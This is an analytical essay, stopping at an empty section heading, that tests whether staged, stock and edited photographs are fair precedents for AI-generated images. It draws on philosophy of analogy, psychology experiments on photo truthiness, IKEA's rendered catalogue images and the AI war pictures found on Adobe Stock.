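# Stock photography and Photoshop as precedents for AI-generated images: where the comparison holds and where it fails

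## What does it mean to say AI images are nothing new?

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a program that turns a written description into a realistic picture. Fortune (2022) reported that it also let people edit pictures without "traditional Photoshop or digital art skills". Phones, chatbots and Photoshop, Adobe's photo-editing software, now include programs of this kind. They produce generated images, which an AI model synthesises from a prompt without a camera recording the scene. When someone worries that such images will deceive people, someone else usually answers, "We've had Photoshop for 35 years."

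Jess Weatherbed's *You're here because you said AI image editing was just like Photoshop* (The Verge, 2024) is a point-by-point reply to the claim that AI images are nothing new. Weatherbed grants that fakery is almost as old as photography. But she argues that phones now do in seconds what used to take a practised editor real work, so fakes may stop being rare and genuine pictures may become harder to verify. She doubts that people will simply adapt or that good laws will arrive in time, and she disputes that everyone was fine after Photoshop.

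George Cairns, who has written photo editing tutorials since 2002, makes a milder case that AI images are nothing new. In Digital Camera World's *You’ve been using AI in photo editing for years*, he points out that Photoshop's healing brush could already cover unwanted power cables with sky, and that the newer AI Remove tool is a more advanced version of the same brush. He places AI imagery on a spectrum from small repairs to whole pictures made from text.

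The argument was still going in September 2026. After a restaurant posted AI pictures of its food on Facebook and commenters noticed that the sauce defied physics, the restaurant's defenders replied that photography had always been fake anyway. *Apparently ‘Photography Is All Fake Anyway’* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes the quarrel and concedes the defenders' strongest evidence, that food stylists have used motor oil in place of syrup. Sataua's Fortune article, *Restaurants have been serving up fake food ads for decades* (2026), makes the same point in its headline and calls AI pictures "just the latest special".

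### History, prediction and advice

All these replies assume the continuity claim, that AI images raise no problem that staged, stock and edited photographs had not already raised. (A stock image is a ready-made picture that a library licenses to many users for many purposes.) The opposing discontinuity claim is that the scale, realism and accessibility of generative tools change the nature of the problem.

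People who say AI images are nothing new can mean different things. Some are making a historical claim, that people faked photographs long before AI. Others are predicting that society will cope with AI images as it coped with Photoshop. PetaPixel's *AI Empowers Fake Photos and Disinformation in Ways Photoshop Never Could* separates the historical claim from the prediction. People who say this often also imply that nobody needs to do anything special this time, such as introducing new labels, laws or newsroom rules.

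People manipulated images long before AI, as Weatherbed and PetaPixel both concede straight away, but this doesn't settle whether we will cope with AI images as well as we coped with earlier fakes. Shopkeepers have coped with forged banknotes for centuries, but it would be odd to conclude that they would cope just as well if every home printer could produce a perfect note.

The advice doesn't follow from the prediction either. Shopkeepers coped partly because banks added watermarks and the police went after forgers. If society got through Photoshop because editors wrote rules and fired the people who broke them, that is a reason to write rules again. The advice could also be sound even though the prediction is wrong, if every available remedy did more harm than good. Weatherbed herself says that a law on edited images would be very hard to write without also covering art, commentary and parody.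 So a person can accept the whole history of photographic fakery and still have no view on what will happen or what anyone should do about it.

### When a precedent carries over

The prediction is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such arguments, in which a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Here the source is Photoshop, the target is generative AI, and the further feature is that people kept trusting photographs enough for practical purposes.

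Listing resemblances is not enough to support a conclusion, because a real resemblance may have no bearing on it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments are too.

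Mary Hesse, writing in 1966, proposed stricter conditions. The feature carried across has to be causally connected to the resemblances, and the properties that caused it in the source must not be among the known differences between the two cases. The Photoshop argument has trouble meeting these conditions. Both tools can fake a picture, but that ability is hardly what helped society cope with fakes. According to PetaPixel, photographs kept their authority because most of them were authentic and a convincing fake took time and ability. If that is right, generative tools remove the cause of the old outcome. A defender of the continuity claim can answer that society coped for another reason, such as people's habit of judging a picture by who published it, and that this habit survives.

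According to the encyclopedia entry, Hesse's causal condition is a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning, based on a list of twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. But he took the list as a reason to run the experiment.

The continuity claim may rest on several precedents, since the darkroom, the airbrush, Photoshop and the phone filter each caused a scare that passed. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has examined a similar inference in medicine and policy, from "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us". Cartwright (2011) argues that induction from past cases needs many varied cases and some reason to think the pattern extends to new ones. One good experiment on the charge of an electron is enough for all electrons, but the colour of birds generalises only sometimes, and causal connections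 are, in her word, "dicey". Photographic scares are few, and each new tool differed from the last in the respect people were arguing about.

The history of stock photography or Photoshop is a guide to AI images only if whatever produced the earlier outcome is still present, however alike the cases look otherwise. If nobody knows what produced that outcome, the precedent is little more than a reason to investigate. The same test applies to pessimists. Someone who argues that retouched magazine covers did harm, and that AI will therefore do more, also has to show that the cause of the harm is still operating.

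For a long time, a newspaper could control the use of Photoshop by having a picture editor ask photographers what they had changed. This worked because the photographers knew the answer and lying was risky. According to PetaPixel, the news business quickly blacklisted most of the relatively few photojournalists who broke the rules. This suggests that editing software poses no great threat to a newspaper with clear rules.

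The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. In its email, the paper warned that features in the new version use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can leave a label in the file identifying the photograph as AI-generated. Adobe says its apps add such labels automatically whenever someone uses a qualifying generative tool, and that nobody can switch them off, according to anoni.net's *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). Even older features such as automated selection may now count as AI, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026). In *The New York Times tells photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027*, the photographer Marco Secchi (2026) points out that it is hard to tell an editor exactly what you changed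 when the software has made a decision you didn't know about.

Of the two old conditions, one still holds: a named person could lose work over a doctored picture. The other has weakened, because photographers can be less sure what happened to their pictures. The lesson therefore fails for the new software as it stands, and the Times made it apply again by sending its photographers back to the old version. A newspaper can do that with people it hires, but not with an anonymous social media account, where neither condition held in the first place.

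### How people make the pictures

Checking these conditions requires knowing what each technique demands. Staging happens in front of the camera, as when two girls in Cottingley, in the north of England, posed with paper cut-outs of fairies in 1917. Retouching alters part of an existing photograph. Compositing joins pieces of different photographs, and a careful compositor has to match the light, the camera angle and the shadows. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers and fact-checkers of the media attached to false claims online, reproduces famous cases of both. In one, someone airbrushed Nikolai Yezhov out of an official picture with Stalin after Yezhov fell from favour. In another, someone added an airliner to a tourist's 1997 snapshot as a joke. Retouching and compositing by hand, in a darkroom or with software, are together called manual manipulation.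 The result may be dishonest, but it is made from material that a camera recorded.

Text-to-image generation does without the camera. Many of the best-known generators are diffusion models, which Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, described as the state of the art for photorealistic pictures. Training such a model starts from an enormous collection of captioned pictures. The training program takes one and mixes in random noise, like the static on an old television. In a common version the mixture is

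√a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

where a runs from nearly 1 (an almost clean picture) down to nearly 0 (almost pure static). A neural network receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, and has to estimate the noise. The program compares the estimate with the noise it really added and adjusts the network slightly to shrink the error. After a vast number of rounds the network estimates noise well at every level.

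To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static with nothing underneath. The network estimates the noise all the same, the program removes some of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes round again, often for a few dozen steps. Broad layout tends to appear early and texture late. The prompt steers every step. In one widespread method the network makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the gap between them:

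estimate used = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

When w is above 1, the picture moves towards images that had similar captions in the training collection. Starting from new static gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce any number of them. No step in the procedure records a real scene. Shadows and lens blur look plausible because the network has learned the regularities of real photographs, even though no object cast the shadows. Some newer generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence, but the user still just types what they want.

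Generative editing applies this to a real photograph. In inpainting, which Bariach and colleagues describe, the user marks a region and types what should go there, and the model fills it to fit the surroundings. By March 2026 Photoshop had an assistant that edits a photo from a description of the change, as Adobe announced in *Image editing just got smarter with AI in Photoshop and Firefly* (2026). According to Fast Company Middle East, this assistant changes only the marked area, whereas many recent AI editors redraw the entire picture and alter small details the user wanted left alone. Those editors produce a picture that is partly recorded and partly generated, with no visible border between the two.

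Cairns is right that there is a spectrum, and the healing brush is on it, but most people used to stay near one end. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a paper on people editing photographs of their own past, reports that before generative AI, everyday editing mostly corrected or beautified photos. Changes to what a photo showed were rare and made largely by skilled users.

### What the picture is for

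None of these techniques is deceptive in itself. A magazine might print a photograph of a flooded subway station above an article on ageing city drains. This use is illustrative, because the photograph introduces the subject without proving anything. If somebody then posts the same photograph with the words "Central Station, this morning", the use is evidential, because the photograph is now a reason to believe that a particular event took place. The rule Dufour and colleagues used to sort their material also helps here. A picture matters to a claim if removing it would leave the claim without its evidence or stop it making sense. Otherwise the picture is decoration.

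Some images fall between illustration and evidence. Customers know that the perfect burger above the counter is there "for illustration purposes only", as The Japan Times (2024) put it. But gen-ai.news argues that diners also use a menu picture to judge portion, texture and ingredients, and that a styled photograph at least shows real materials, while a generated one may show a dish no kitchen has ever made. The use of motor oil as syrup in food photographs weakens that contrast a little, though the pancakes under it were presumably real. To the extent that diners choose by the picture, they are using it as evidence, even if the small print calls it an illustration.

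The flood picture can also mislead in two ways. The first is content manipulation, where the deception lies in what the picture shows. Adding a shark to the water, as somebody did in one of the examples in *AMMEBA*, is content manipulation, and so is generating the whole flood from a prompt and passing it off as real. The second is context manipulation, where the picture may be genuine but the story attached to it is false, as when someone claims that a flood from ten years ago happened today. *AMMEBA* also includes a chickadee figurine passed off as the world's smallest bird and a Singapore resort presented as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya.

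The claim that AI images are nothing new is much stronger when it concerns real photos presented in a false context. Writing a false caption never took skill or money, so AI can hardly make it easier or cheaper. But someone who can't find a real photo to fit a false claim can now generate an image that does.

### Scale, realism and accessibility

The discontinuity claim also combines separate changes in accessibility, realism and scale. Accessibility concerns who can make a convincing picture and how much skill, time and money they need. Realism concerns how hard it is for viewers to tell the result from a photograph, and scale concerns how many such pictures are in circulation. Bariach and colleagues list lower entry barriers, photorealistic output and the surge in distribution separately, but popular arguments tend to treat them as one change. PetaPixel asks its readers to imagine how many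 images 100 people with AI generators could make in a minute, when 100 talented digital artists could make almost none. This is a fair point about capacity, but it doesn't show how many of those pictures anybody would post or how many viewers would believe them.

The three don't always occur together. "Shrimp Jesus", an AI-generated picture that went viral in 2024, reached a large audience without being a plausible record of anything. In 1995, a first-rate retoucher could make a single realistic picture in a week, but it was expensive. An experiment in which viewers mistake generated faces for photographs therefore doesn't show how many such faces are in circulation, and a count of fakes in fact-checkers' files doesn't show how convincing they were. Which kind of evidence matters most depends on why people coped with Photoshop. The counts matter most if they coped because fakes were scarce,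 and the experiments matter most if they coped because clumsy edits were easy to spot.

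## Were stock photographs already artificial before AI?

Stock photography may be a closer precedent for AI-generated images than Photoshop, which is the usual comparison. A stock photographer can depict a scene that never happened by hiring people to act it out, without editing the photograph. Advertisers and publishers used such pictures for decades, and most readers seem to have accepted them.

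### From filing cabinets to 25-cent pictures

*The Stock Photo Industry and Generative AI* (Wolff, 2025) dates the stock business to the 1920s. The pictures in the early libraries were not especially artificial. Magazines sent photographers on assignments and printed only a handful of the frames, and libraries filed the outtakes by subject. Picture researchers at textbook publishers, who knew what each library specialised in, borrowed the original slides and returned them after printing. An old stock picture of a harvest therefore often showed an actual harvest, photographed for another article.

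Posed pictures took over much of commercial stock photography in the 1980s and 1990s. Libraries began mailing thick printed catalogues to advertising agencies and design firms, and photographers began hiring models for pictures made only to be licensed. A customer could now license a picture of a smiling family on a beach without paying for the trip or risking rain.

In the 1990s a company called PhotoDisc sold pictures on CD-ROM with a licence for almost any commercial use. *A Seismic Stock Shift* (Smith, 2023) describes one of its popular series, which showed ordinary objects on a white background. Getty Images bought PhotoDisc in 1997, and over the next few years the larger companies took over many specialist libraries and put the pictures online, where customers could search by keyword. Microstock sites then began selling cheap pictures from anyone with a decent digital camera. iStockPhoto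 started in 2000 as a site where photographers swapped pictures, and began charging 25 cents an image after a large hosting bill. Alamy, another library, now offers more than 390 million images.

This history weakens one part of the discontinuity claim. Twenty years before DALL-E 2, someone who only needed a picture of a business meeting could already buy a professional-looking one very cheaply. But customers had to choose from what the library held. Smith points out that a stock library, unlike a generator, could not produce a variation on a picture to order.

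### How a posed picture earns its keep

Stock photographers usually have to guess the brief that a client would give them for an ordinary commission. The photography scholar Paul Frosh, whose work is discussed in *Lost in Compression* (Malevé, 2024), describes a chain of such guesses. Photographers look at what has sold and estimate what agencies will want, agencies estimate what advertisers will want, and advertisers estimate what consumers will understand. Frosh calls the resulting photograph "deliberately probabilistic".

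Suppose a stock photographer guesses that companies will need pictures about burnout. The photographer hires a model, borrows an office and asks the model to put her head in her hands. The model signs a release permitting commercial use of her likeness, and the owner of the office may have to sign a release too. The picture then needs keywords. Some describe the model's age, ethnicity, clothing and hair colour. Others name a mood or a concept, and these matter just as much, because a customer is more likely to type "overwhelmed" than "woman, desk, grey cardigan". Each buyer pays for a licence, the photographer receives a percentage, and the file normally stays on sale to everyone else.

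The profit in stock photography comes from reuse, so the best picture fits many stories. Malevé's example is a photograph of workers on a construction site, which could advertise insurance, announce public investment or accompany an article about raising the retirement age. The picture has to be vague enough for all three uses. Anything that ties it to a particular place or week makes it harder to sell.

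This also made stock pictures fairly easy to spot. Smith complains that the same models and settings keep turning up, and one model, the Hungarian engineer András Arató, became an internet joke as "Hide the Pain Harold". Few people who recognise Arató will think he is really the pensioner described in an article. A generator can supply a new face every time, so readers lose this accidental warning.

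The libraries also kept a more deliberate safeguard by separating editorial from commercial images. According to Wolff, they supply authentic news, sport and cultural photographs to the media, and posed pictures with signed releases to advertisers. Buyers could therefore tell which pictures were supposed to document something, and the distinction became more important once Adobe Stock began selling AI images.

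### The chair that no camera recorded

Well before text-to-image AI, catalogue publishers had started making images without the people and camera that a posed photograph needs. The V&A museum in London holds what it describes as the first computer-generated image in an IKEA catalogue, a picture of a wooden chair called Bertil. Three interns made it in 2005 for the 2006 catalogue, where it appeared among ordinary studio photographs. "I don't think anyone noticed, and that's the whole intention," said Martin Enthed, who went on to run IKEA's Digital Lab.

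A rendered picture starts with a three-dimensional model of the object. The artist assigns materials to the surfaces and places virtual lights and a virtual camera, and the software calculates how the scene would look from that camera. For Bertil, the interns took the wood grain from photographs of real wood.

According to a correction in Slate (2014), 75 percent of IKEA's pictures of single products were computer-generated, but the company still photographed most of its catalogue in its studio in Älmhult, Sweden. The figure is often misquoted as 75 percent of the whole catalogue, as Slate itself first reported. Two years earlier, 12 percent of all catalogue and online images were computer-generated. By 2018, according to the V&A, Enthed put the share of images made by software at 95 percent, though it is unclear exactly which images he was counting.

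IKEA's main motive was logistics. Enthed explains in HuffPost's *Most Of The Pics In Ikea's Catalog Are Computer Generated* that kitchens were the most expensive thing to shoot. (The headline repeats the error that Slate corrected.) The company had to ship in ovens and fridges, photograph them and ship them out again, and kitchens for Japan and Germany look different. With rendering, it could reuse the same digital models in all of them.

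IKEA's renders were good enough to fool colleagues of the team that made them. Real-Time Rendering's *IKEA Reality* quotes a story about a complaint in 2009 that 200 product images were terrible and that the team should stop using computer graphics. When the team checked, the bad pictures were photographs and the few good ones were renders. Other firms followed IKEA. In Dezeen's *"No-one has realised" that most homeware catalogue images are renderings*, Richard Benson, whose studio Pikcells sells such images, said that most kitchen, bedroom and bathroom companies were using them. He had an interest in saying so, but IKEA's experience makes his claim believable.

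So photorealistic pictures of things that never stood in front of a camera were already circulating in enormous numbers, with little obvious harm to shoppers. Shoppers use catalogue pictures as evidence of what they will get, much as diners use menu pictures. But IKEA built its digital chair to match a chair it was about to sell, and a customer who found that the legs were a different shape could complain. A generated menu picture has no such connection to a real dish unless somebody checks it against what the kitchen serves.

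Rendering was also slow to set up. IKEA needed a bank of 25,000 digital models, and it made its 3D artists learn photography and its photographers learn 3D. The precedent shows that realism alone did not cause trouble when a few accountable companies controlled it, but we can't learn much from it about what happens when anyone can make realistic images.

### The prompt as a search

The art historian Matthias Bruhn calls stock images "image-concept couplings", according to Meyer in *Platform Realism*. The woman with her head in her hands is coupled to "burnout", and a handshake might be coupled to "trust". The photograph looks like a record of a situation, but it is meant to convey a concept at a glance.

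Meyer, a media scholar, argues that image generators extend this. He begins by noting that pictures online are surrounded by captions, labels and the hidden descriptions that web pages attach to images. Developers collected billions of these picture-text pairs to train their models. Stock libraries are an obvious source because they have spent years carefully describing their pictures. Malevé recounts that Getty has accused Stability AI, the company behind the generator Stable Diffusion, of copying more than 12 million of its photographs along with their captions.

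Meyer stresses that a model doesn't keep the pictures it was trained on to cut up and reassemble, so its output is nothing like a collage. A prompt narrows a huge space of possible pictures to one region, so he thinks it resembles a search command more than a description that the machine translates into an image. The user types a few words, looks at a selection, and tries again with different words, much as a designer does in a stock library.

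Meyer calls the output an "instant stock image". If someone asks for a sunny afternoon in a park, the generator combines the patterns that go with "park", "afternoon" and "sunny" into a generic park that has never existed. Meyer calls the general style "platform realism", a term he takes from Jacob Birken. It covers generic pictures that companies have tuned to match a description, please customers and resemble images people already know. In March 2023, the default style of the generator Midjourney became a stock-photo look.

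The search comparison is a good one, and older than it looks. Otto Bettmann, who founded a famous picture archive in the 1930s, once imagined a customer sending a coded request to an electronic picture pool and soon receiving the right photographs. One of his examples, which Malevé quotes, was "Thomas Jefferson eating spaghetti". No archive could have supplied that photograph, because Jefferson died before anyone had been photographed. A real search can find nothing, which is informative, whereas a generator nearly always returns something.

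Meyer also limits the parallel, writing that stock images come mostly from artistic choices and conventions, whereas generated images come from statistical calculation. Each of millions of pictures of sunny parks contributes a tiny fraction to a generated one. Malevé gives this contrast less weight because, on Frosh's account, the stock agency was already a machine for predicting what would sell. For Malevé, the deeper difference between an agency and a generator is who owns the pictures and who gets paid.

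Malevé is right that both systems favour the typical. But Frosh's probabilities are people's guesses about a market, and after guessing, someone still has to photograph something. The camera then records whatever is in front of it, including things nobody guessed.

### One nurse, four pictures

A website wants to illustrate an article about staff shortages with a picture of a nurse leaning against a hospital corridor wall, her eyes shut. It can get the picture in four ways.

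A news photographer might have taken the picture during a night shift, with a caption giving the nurse's name, the hospital and the date. A reader with reason to trust the photographer and the publisher may believe that this woman stood in that corridor on that night. That belief depends partly on the caption, since the picture alone doesn't show the date. Even then, the reader can't conclude that understaffing had exhausted the nurse, who may have just had a headache.

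The reader can infer much less from the posed stock version. A woman stood in front of a camera, in a place that looks like a corridor. She may be an actor, and the photographer may have told her to look tired. The photograph is still a record, but of a modelling session. *The Automation of Style* (Palmer and Sluis, 2024) describes how a lens captures details that nobody intended, and such details can be evidence. A fire notice in Polish on the corridor wall, for example, would suggest that the session took place in Poland.

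A 3D render of a nurse in a corridor doesn't show a real woman. If the artist worked from the architect's drawings, a reader could learn the width of the corridor from the render, just as IKEA's customers learned the shape of a chair, but she couldn't learn anything about a real nurse.

The generated version lacks even the digital corridor. Palmer and Sluis, following earlier work by Meyer, point out that ordinary computer graphics simulate a camera and the physics of light, while image generators reproduce visual patterns. A Polish fire notice in this picture would give no reason to believe anything about Poland. At most, the reader may infer something about how pictures labelled "nurse" tend to look, and even that inference is shaky. Such a picture is also a poor guide to who does a job. Wolff cites a Bloomberg analysis of more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion images in which most of the people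 in well-paid jobs were men with lighter skin.

For the article about staff shortages, all four pictures serve the same purpose, and none of them is evidence of a shortage. The continuity claim is strongest here. An editor who was happy with the posed nurse can hardly object that the generated one is less true, though he may object for other reasons, such as the effect on the photographer's income.

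Suppose someone posts a picture of a nurse with the words "our local hospital, last night". A posed stock photograph would be as misleading here as a generated image. This is context manipulation, and it is common. *Beyond (Mis)Representation* examines a sample of COVID-19 misinformation in which 35 percent of the items used a picture or video with a false label, while about 10 percent used an edited one. But a sceptic may find the posed photograph in a stock library, listed with its keywords, whereas the generated image may have no earlier original to find.

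### Pictures that prove nothing

A picture can lead people to believe something it doesn't justify. Psychologists have tested this with photographs that are related to a claim but give no evidence for it, as is true of most stock images.

In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (2012), Newman, Garry and colleagues showed 92 students in New Zealand the names of 80 celebrities, half of them fairly well known and half obscure. Half the names came with a photograph of the person at work. The students quickly judged whether a claim about each celebrity was true, which was "This famous person is alive" for some students and "This famous person is dead" for the others.

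The researchers measured each student's leaning towards the answer "true", whether or not it was correct. The usual formula is

c = −½ × [z(share of true claims called true) + z(share of false claims called true)]

where z turns a percentage into a distance from 50 percent on the bell curve. Someone who answers "true" to 60 percent of the true claims and 60 percent of the false ones scores about −0.25, and a negative score means a leaning towards "true".

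The same photographs made people more likely to believe that a person was alive and more likely to believe that he was dead, mainly when the name was obscure. A picture of a politician at a podium might be weak evidence that he is alive, but it can hardly also be evidence that he is dead. The pattern was the same in a repeat with 48 Canadian students. In another experiment, with 70 students, photographs had a similar effect on difficult trivia. Students were more inclined to accept that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches when they saw a photograph of macadamia nuts.

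Newman and colleagues suspect that the extra detail in a photograph helps people imagine a claim, and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Trust in photographs as such seems a weaker explanation, because in a further experiment, with 54 students, a short verbal description of the photograph had about the same effect as the photograph. Later work also fits their idea. In *When photos backfire*, Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) gave people claims that one commodity, such as shrimp, would rise more in price than another. A photograph of the first commodity made people more likely to accept the claim, while a photograph of the second made them less likely to. If photographs simply made any claim seem true, both should have increased acceptance.

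Newman says in Open Forum's *Photos encourage people to believe ‘fake news’* that a claim about a politician becomes more believable beside a photo of them, "even if it is just a stock photo".

How much related photographs affect belief outside the laboratory depends on the comparison people are making. Newman, Garry and colleagues ran eight more experiments for *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*. In the first three, each with a little over 200 people, everyone saw a mixture of claims with related photographs, unrelated photographs and no photograph, and the related ones raised belief by about 0.16 on the c scale. In the last two, with 301 people each, some participants saw a related photograph with every claim and others never saw one. The effect vanished (estimate −0.02, 95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.07).

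This complicates the argument that stock photographs mislead the public. Meyer observes that publishing software is now designed for nearly every entry to have a picture. If every headline in a feed has one, readers have no bare headlines to compare it with, and the advantage of having a picture may largely disappear.

The effect is also small. *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments. In the fourth, 202 students called 66 percent of the claims true when they had seen a photograph and 63 percent when they had not. The fifth found no reliable difference. Repetition had a much larger effect. In the fourth experiment, students who had seen the claims in an earlier phase called 73 percent of them true, compared with 56 percent for students seeing them for the first time.

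Most replications have found the effect, but some have not. According to King-Nyberg's review, *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) retested participants two days later without the photographs and found that the effect had hardly faded. *A picture corrects a thousand words* (2024) found no effect immediately or after 48 hours. King-Nyberg puts the typical effect at about a fifth of a standard deviation and warns that even this estimate may be too high because failed studies may have gone unpublished.

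The most reasonable reading is that the effect is small but real. Even a small effect shows that an honest, unaltered photograph can shift belief in a claim it doesn't support, so "it's only an illustration" was never a complete defence. The proposed mechanism doesn't require a camera, so a generated image of a bowl of macadamia nuts would presumably work as well as a photograph of one.

An image generator can make a picture that appears to prove a claim. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) tested whether 212 Americans believed false headlines more when the pictures looked realistic. They wrote a false news headline to fit each of 20 photograph-like Midjourney images, then mixed these with 20 real pictures and true headlines. Participants rated how realistic each picture was, then saw the headline and rated how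 much evidence the picture gave for it. Later they rated their belief in the headline from 0 to 10. For the false headlines, belief was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence.

These are correlations, and Guo and colleagues did not measure how much people initially believed the false headlines without the pictures. People may find both a picture realistic and its headline believable because the event seems likely, so the study can't show how much the pictures added to belief. After the researchers told participants which headlines were false, average belief in them fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and how realistic the picture had looked no longer made a detectable difference.

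## What happened when AI images entered stock libraries and the news?

Adobe Stock began accepting AI images in December 2022, according to iClarified's *Adobe to Sell Stock Images Generated By AI* (2022). Its customers have since searched photographs and generated images together, which makes the library a good place to test the comparison with stock photography. If the continuity claim is right, people should use generated images much as they used photographs, and little else should change.

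### Half of one library

The stock photographer Robert Kneschke counted 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2023, or 2.5 percent of the library, and 313 million in April 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated*. By April 2025 the library also held 342 million other images, which contributors had uploaded over about 20 years. Kneschke says the AI images took three years, but Adobe had been accepting them for less than two and a half. Adobe disputes his percentage but gave no alternative figure in its statement to PetaPixel.

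A more recent count gives nearly the same share. *Image Market* (Bauernschmitt, 2026), a survey of the German picture trade, took figures from the libraries' own websites on 9 March 2026. Adobe Stock listed 894 million files, of which 432.5 million, or 48 percent, were AI images. The number of non-AI files rises by about 120 million between the two counts, so they may not cover the same kinds of file. If the AI figures are comparable, growth has slowed from more than 29 million AI images a month in early 2025 to roughly 11 million. Adobe introduced upload limits in May 2025, after the wait for publication had stretched to more than two months in some cases and photographers had complained of mass rejections.

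The other libraries in this count hold far fewer AI images than Adobe's. In March 2026 Getty listed 273 million pictures and no AI content, while Shutterstock had about 9 million AI images out of 543 million. Twelve smaller agencies told Bauernschmitt that 3,050 of their combined 20.7 million pictures were AI-generated.

A stock library can also fill up with AI images that are rarely published. Bauernschmitt asked picture buyers at newspapers, magazines, advertising agencies and similar businesses what they had published. AI images made up 1.7 percent of their pictures in 2025, up from 1.1 percent in 2024. Two thirds of the publications used at least some, and among those the average share was 11 percent, which suggests that publications that print few pictures rely on AI images more. Trade associations recruited the participants, so they may not be typical, but the sample can't explain a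 gap as large as that between AI images' 48 percent share of a library and their 1.7 percent share of published pictures.

The gap makes sense because stock photographers who had to hire a model for each picture had a reason to think carefully about what would sell. With an image generator, contributors can upload every idea they have. Adobe now tells contributors to submit no more than three similar versions of a picture.

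Adobe's traditional stock business shrank even as its library grew. On Adobe's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the executive David Wadhwani said that the business "saw a steeper decline than we expected". Shantanu Narayen, the chief executive, put its size at about $450 million. He added that people still like to start a project from a piece of content, but that this content is increasingly generative. Presumably many customers who used to license a picture now type a prompt instead. In Bauernschmitt's survey, 65 percent of the buyers in advertising and public relations expected AI to make them buy less archive material, compared with 40 percent of those in journalism.

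This is good evidence for one part of the continuity claim. Many buyers evidently regard generated images as substitutes for stock photographs and are spending their money accordingly. But an image that someone generates themselves never goes through a library, so no library can require a label or a signed release for it.

### The picture of the explosion

By early November 2023, about a month into the war in Gaza, the Australian news site Crikey had noticed that the first result for "Palestine" on Adobe Stock was a realistic picture of a missile attack on a city. Its title was "Conflict between Israel and Palestine generative AI", and Adobe's site marked it as AI-generated. Nothing required customers to pass that label on, and a handful of small news outlets, blogs and newsletters published the picture without telling their readers it was AI-generated.

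Other reporters soon found more such pictures. PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock is Selling AI-Generated Images of the Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023) reported that the overwhelming majority of Adobe Stock's results for "Israel-Palestine conflict" were AI images. The Washington Post's *These look like prizewinning photos. They’re AI fakes* (2023) found a lower share for "Gaza", with more than 3,000 labelled AI images among some 13,000 results. Several of the top results, including pictures of frightened children fleeing a ruined neighbourhood, appeared to be AI images without a label. The Post also found more than 15,000 AI images for "Ukraine war", and some AI pictures of the 2023 Maui wildfires that looked strikingly like photojournalists' work.

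The libraries had different policies on AI images. Getty had banned them from its library and was building a generator trained only on its creative pictures, not its news photographs. Shutterstock had let OpenAI train DALL-E on its library and allowed subscribers to generate pictures and upload them. A search there for "Gaza" found about 130 AI images, few of them as realistic as Adobe's. Craig Peters, Getty's chief executive, criticised Adobe for relying on contributors to label their own work, especially as anyone using the pictures can easily remove the labels. Getty competes with Adobe, but the Post's findings support his criticism of self-labelling, and the republication of the explosion picture without a label supports his point about removal.

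The Washington Post found no sign that the explosion picture or any other AI stock image had gone viral or misled large numbers of people. One AI picture of Gaza did reach a large audience, but it came from a TikTok slide show with 1.3 million views, not a stock library. It showed a Palestinian mother with three children, and the actress Rosie O'Donnell shared it. The slide show's creator had used Microsoft's Bing to adapt a single real photograph. He didn't need a stock library, and neither would anyone else who set out to deceive people.

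Adobe first replied that it labelled the images and that they were only conceptual illustrations. Later in November it changed its rules. Đuđić quotes the new rules at length in *Adobe Stock sharpens rules over AI images illustrating real events*. Contributors could no longer give an AI image a title implying that it showed a real newsworthy event. Publishers had to mark stock content clearly in editorial work and could lose their rights to a picture if they used it to deceive. Adobe also promised clearer labels and a record inside each downloaded file showing that the image was made with AI.

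*Generic War Imaginaries* (Spaggiari, Gemini and Brilli, 2024) compared the policies of several libraries and found that, despite the ban on titles, Adobe still allowed references to real events in keywords. Because the search engine can match keywords, a picture with a vague title could still turn up in a search for a particular war. In January 2025, a search for "Israel Hamas" on Adobe Stock still brought up plenty of AI images, according to PetaPixel's *Designers Complain AI is Making Stock Photo Websites ‘Unusable’*. The first was an explosion titled "Airstrike on the city, burning houses".

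Adobe has since tightened its written rules. As of June 2026, its *Generative AI content guidelines* forbid prompts, titles and keywords that imply a real newsworthy event. Contributors must tick a box for every AI image and another if the people in it are fictional. Adobe also keeps AI images out of its Illustrative Editorial collection. However, realistic AI images still go under "Photos", and contributors need not label a photograph if they only used AI to extend the background or remove a distracting person. An unlabelled photograph may therefore follow the rules and still make a place look larger or emptier than it was.

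The rule is harder to enforce than to write, because Adobe can read a title but often can't know what a contributor typed into another company's generator. On Adobe's user forum, in a thread called *Adobe Stock is no longer fit for professional use*, one customer describes downloading ten files for a project and realising while editing that at least three were AI-generated. Another, in February 2026, complains of having to guess which files need a disclosure because so many are mislabelled. People rarely post on a forum when nothing has gone wrong, so these complaints don't show how common the problem is, but they do suggest that even careful buyers download AI images without realising it.

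### Who published the pictures, and as what?

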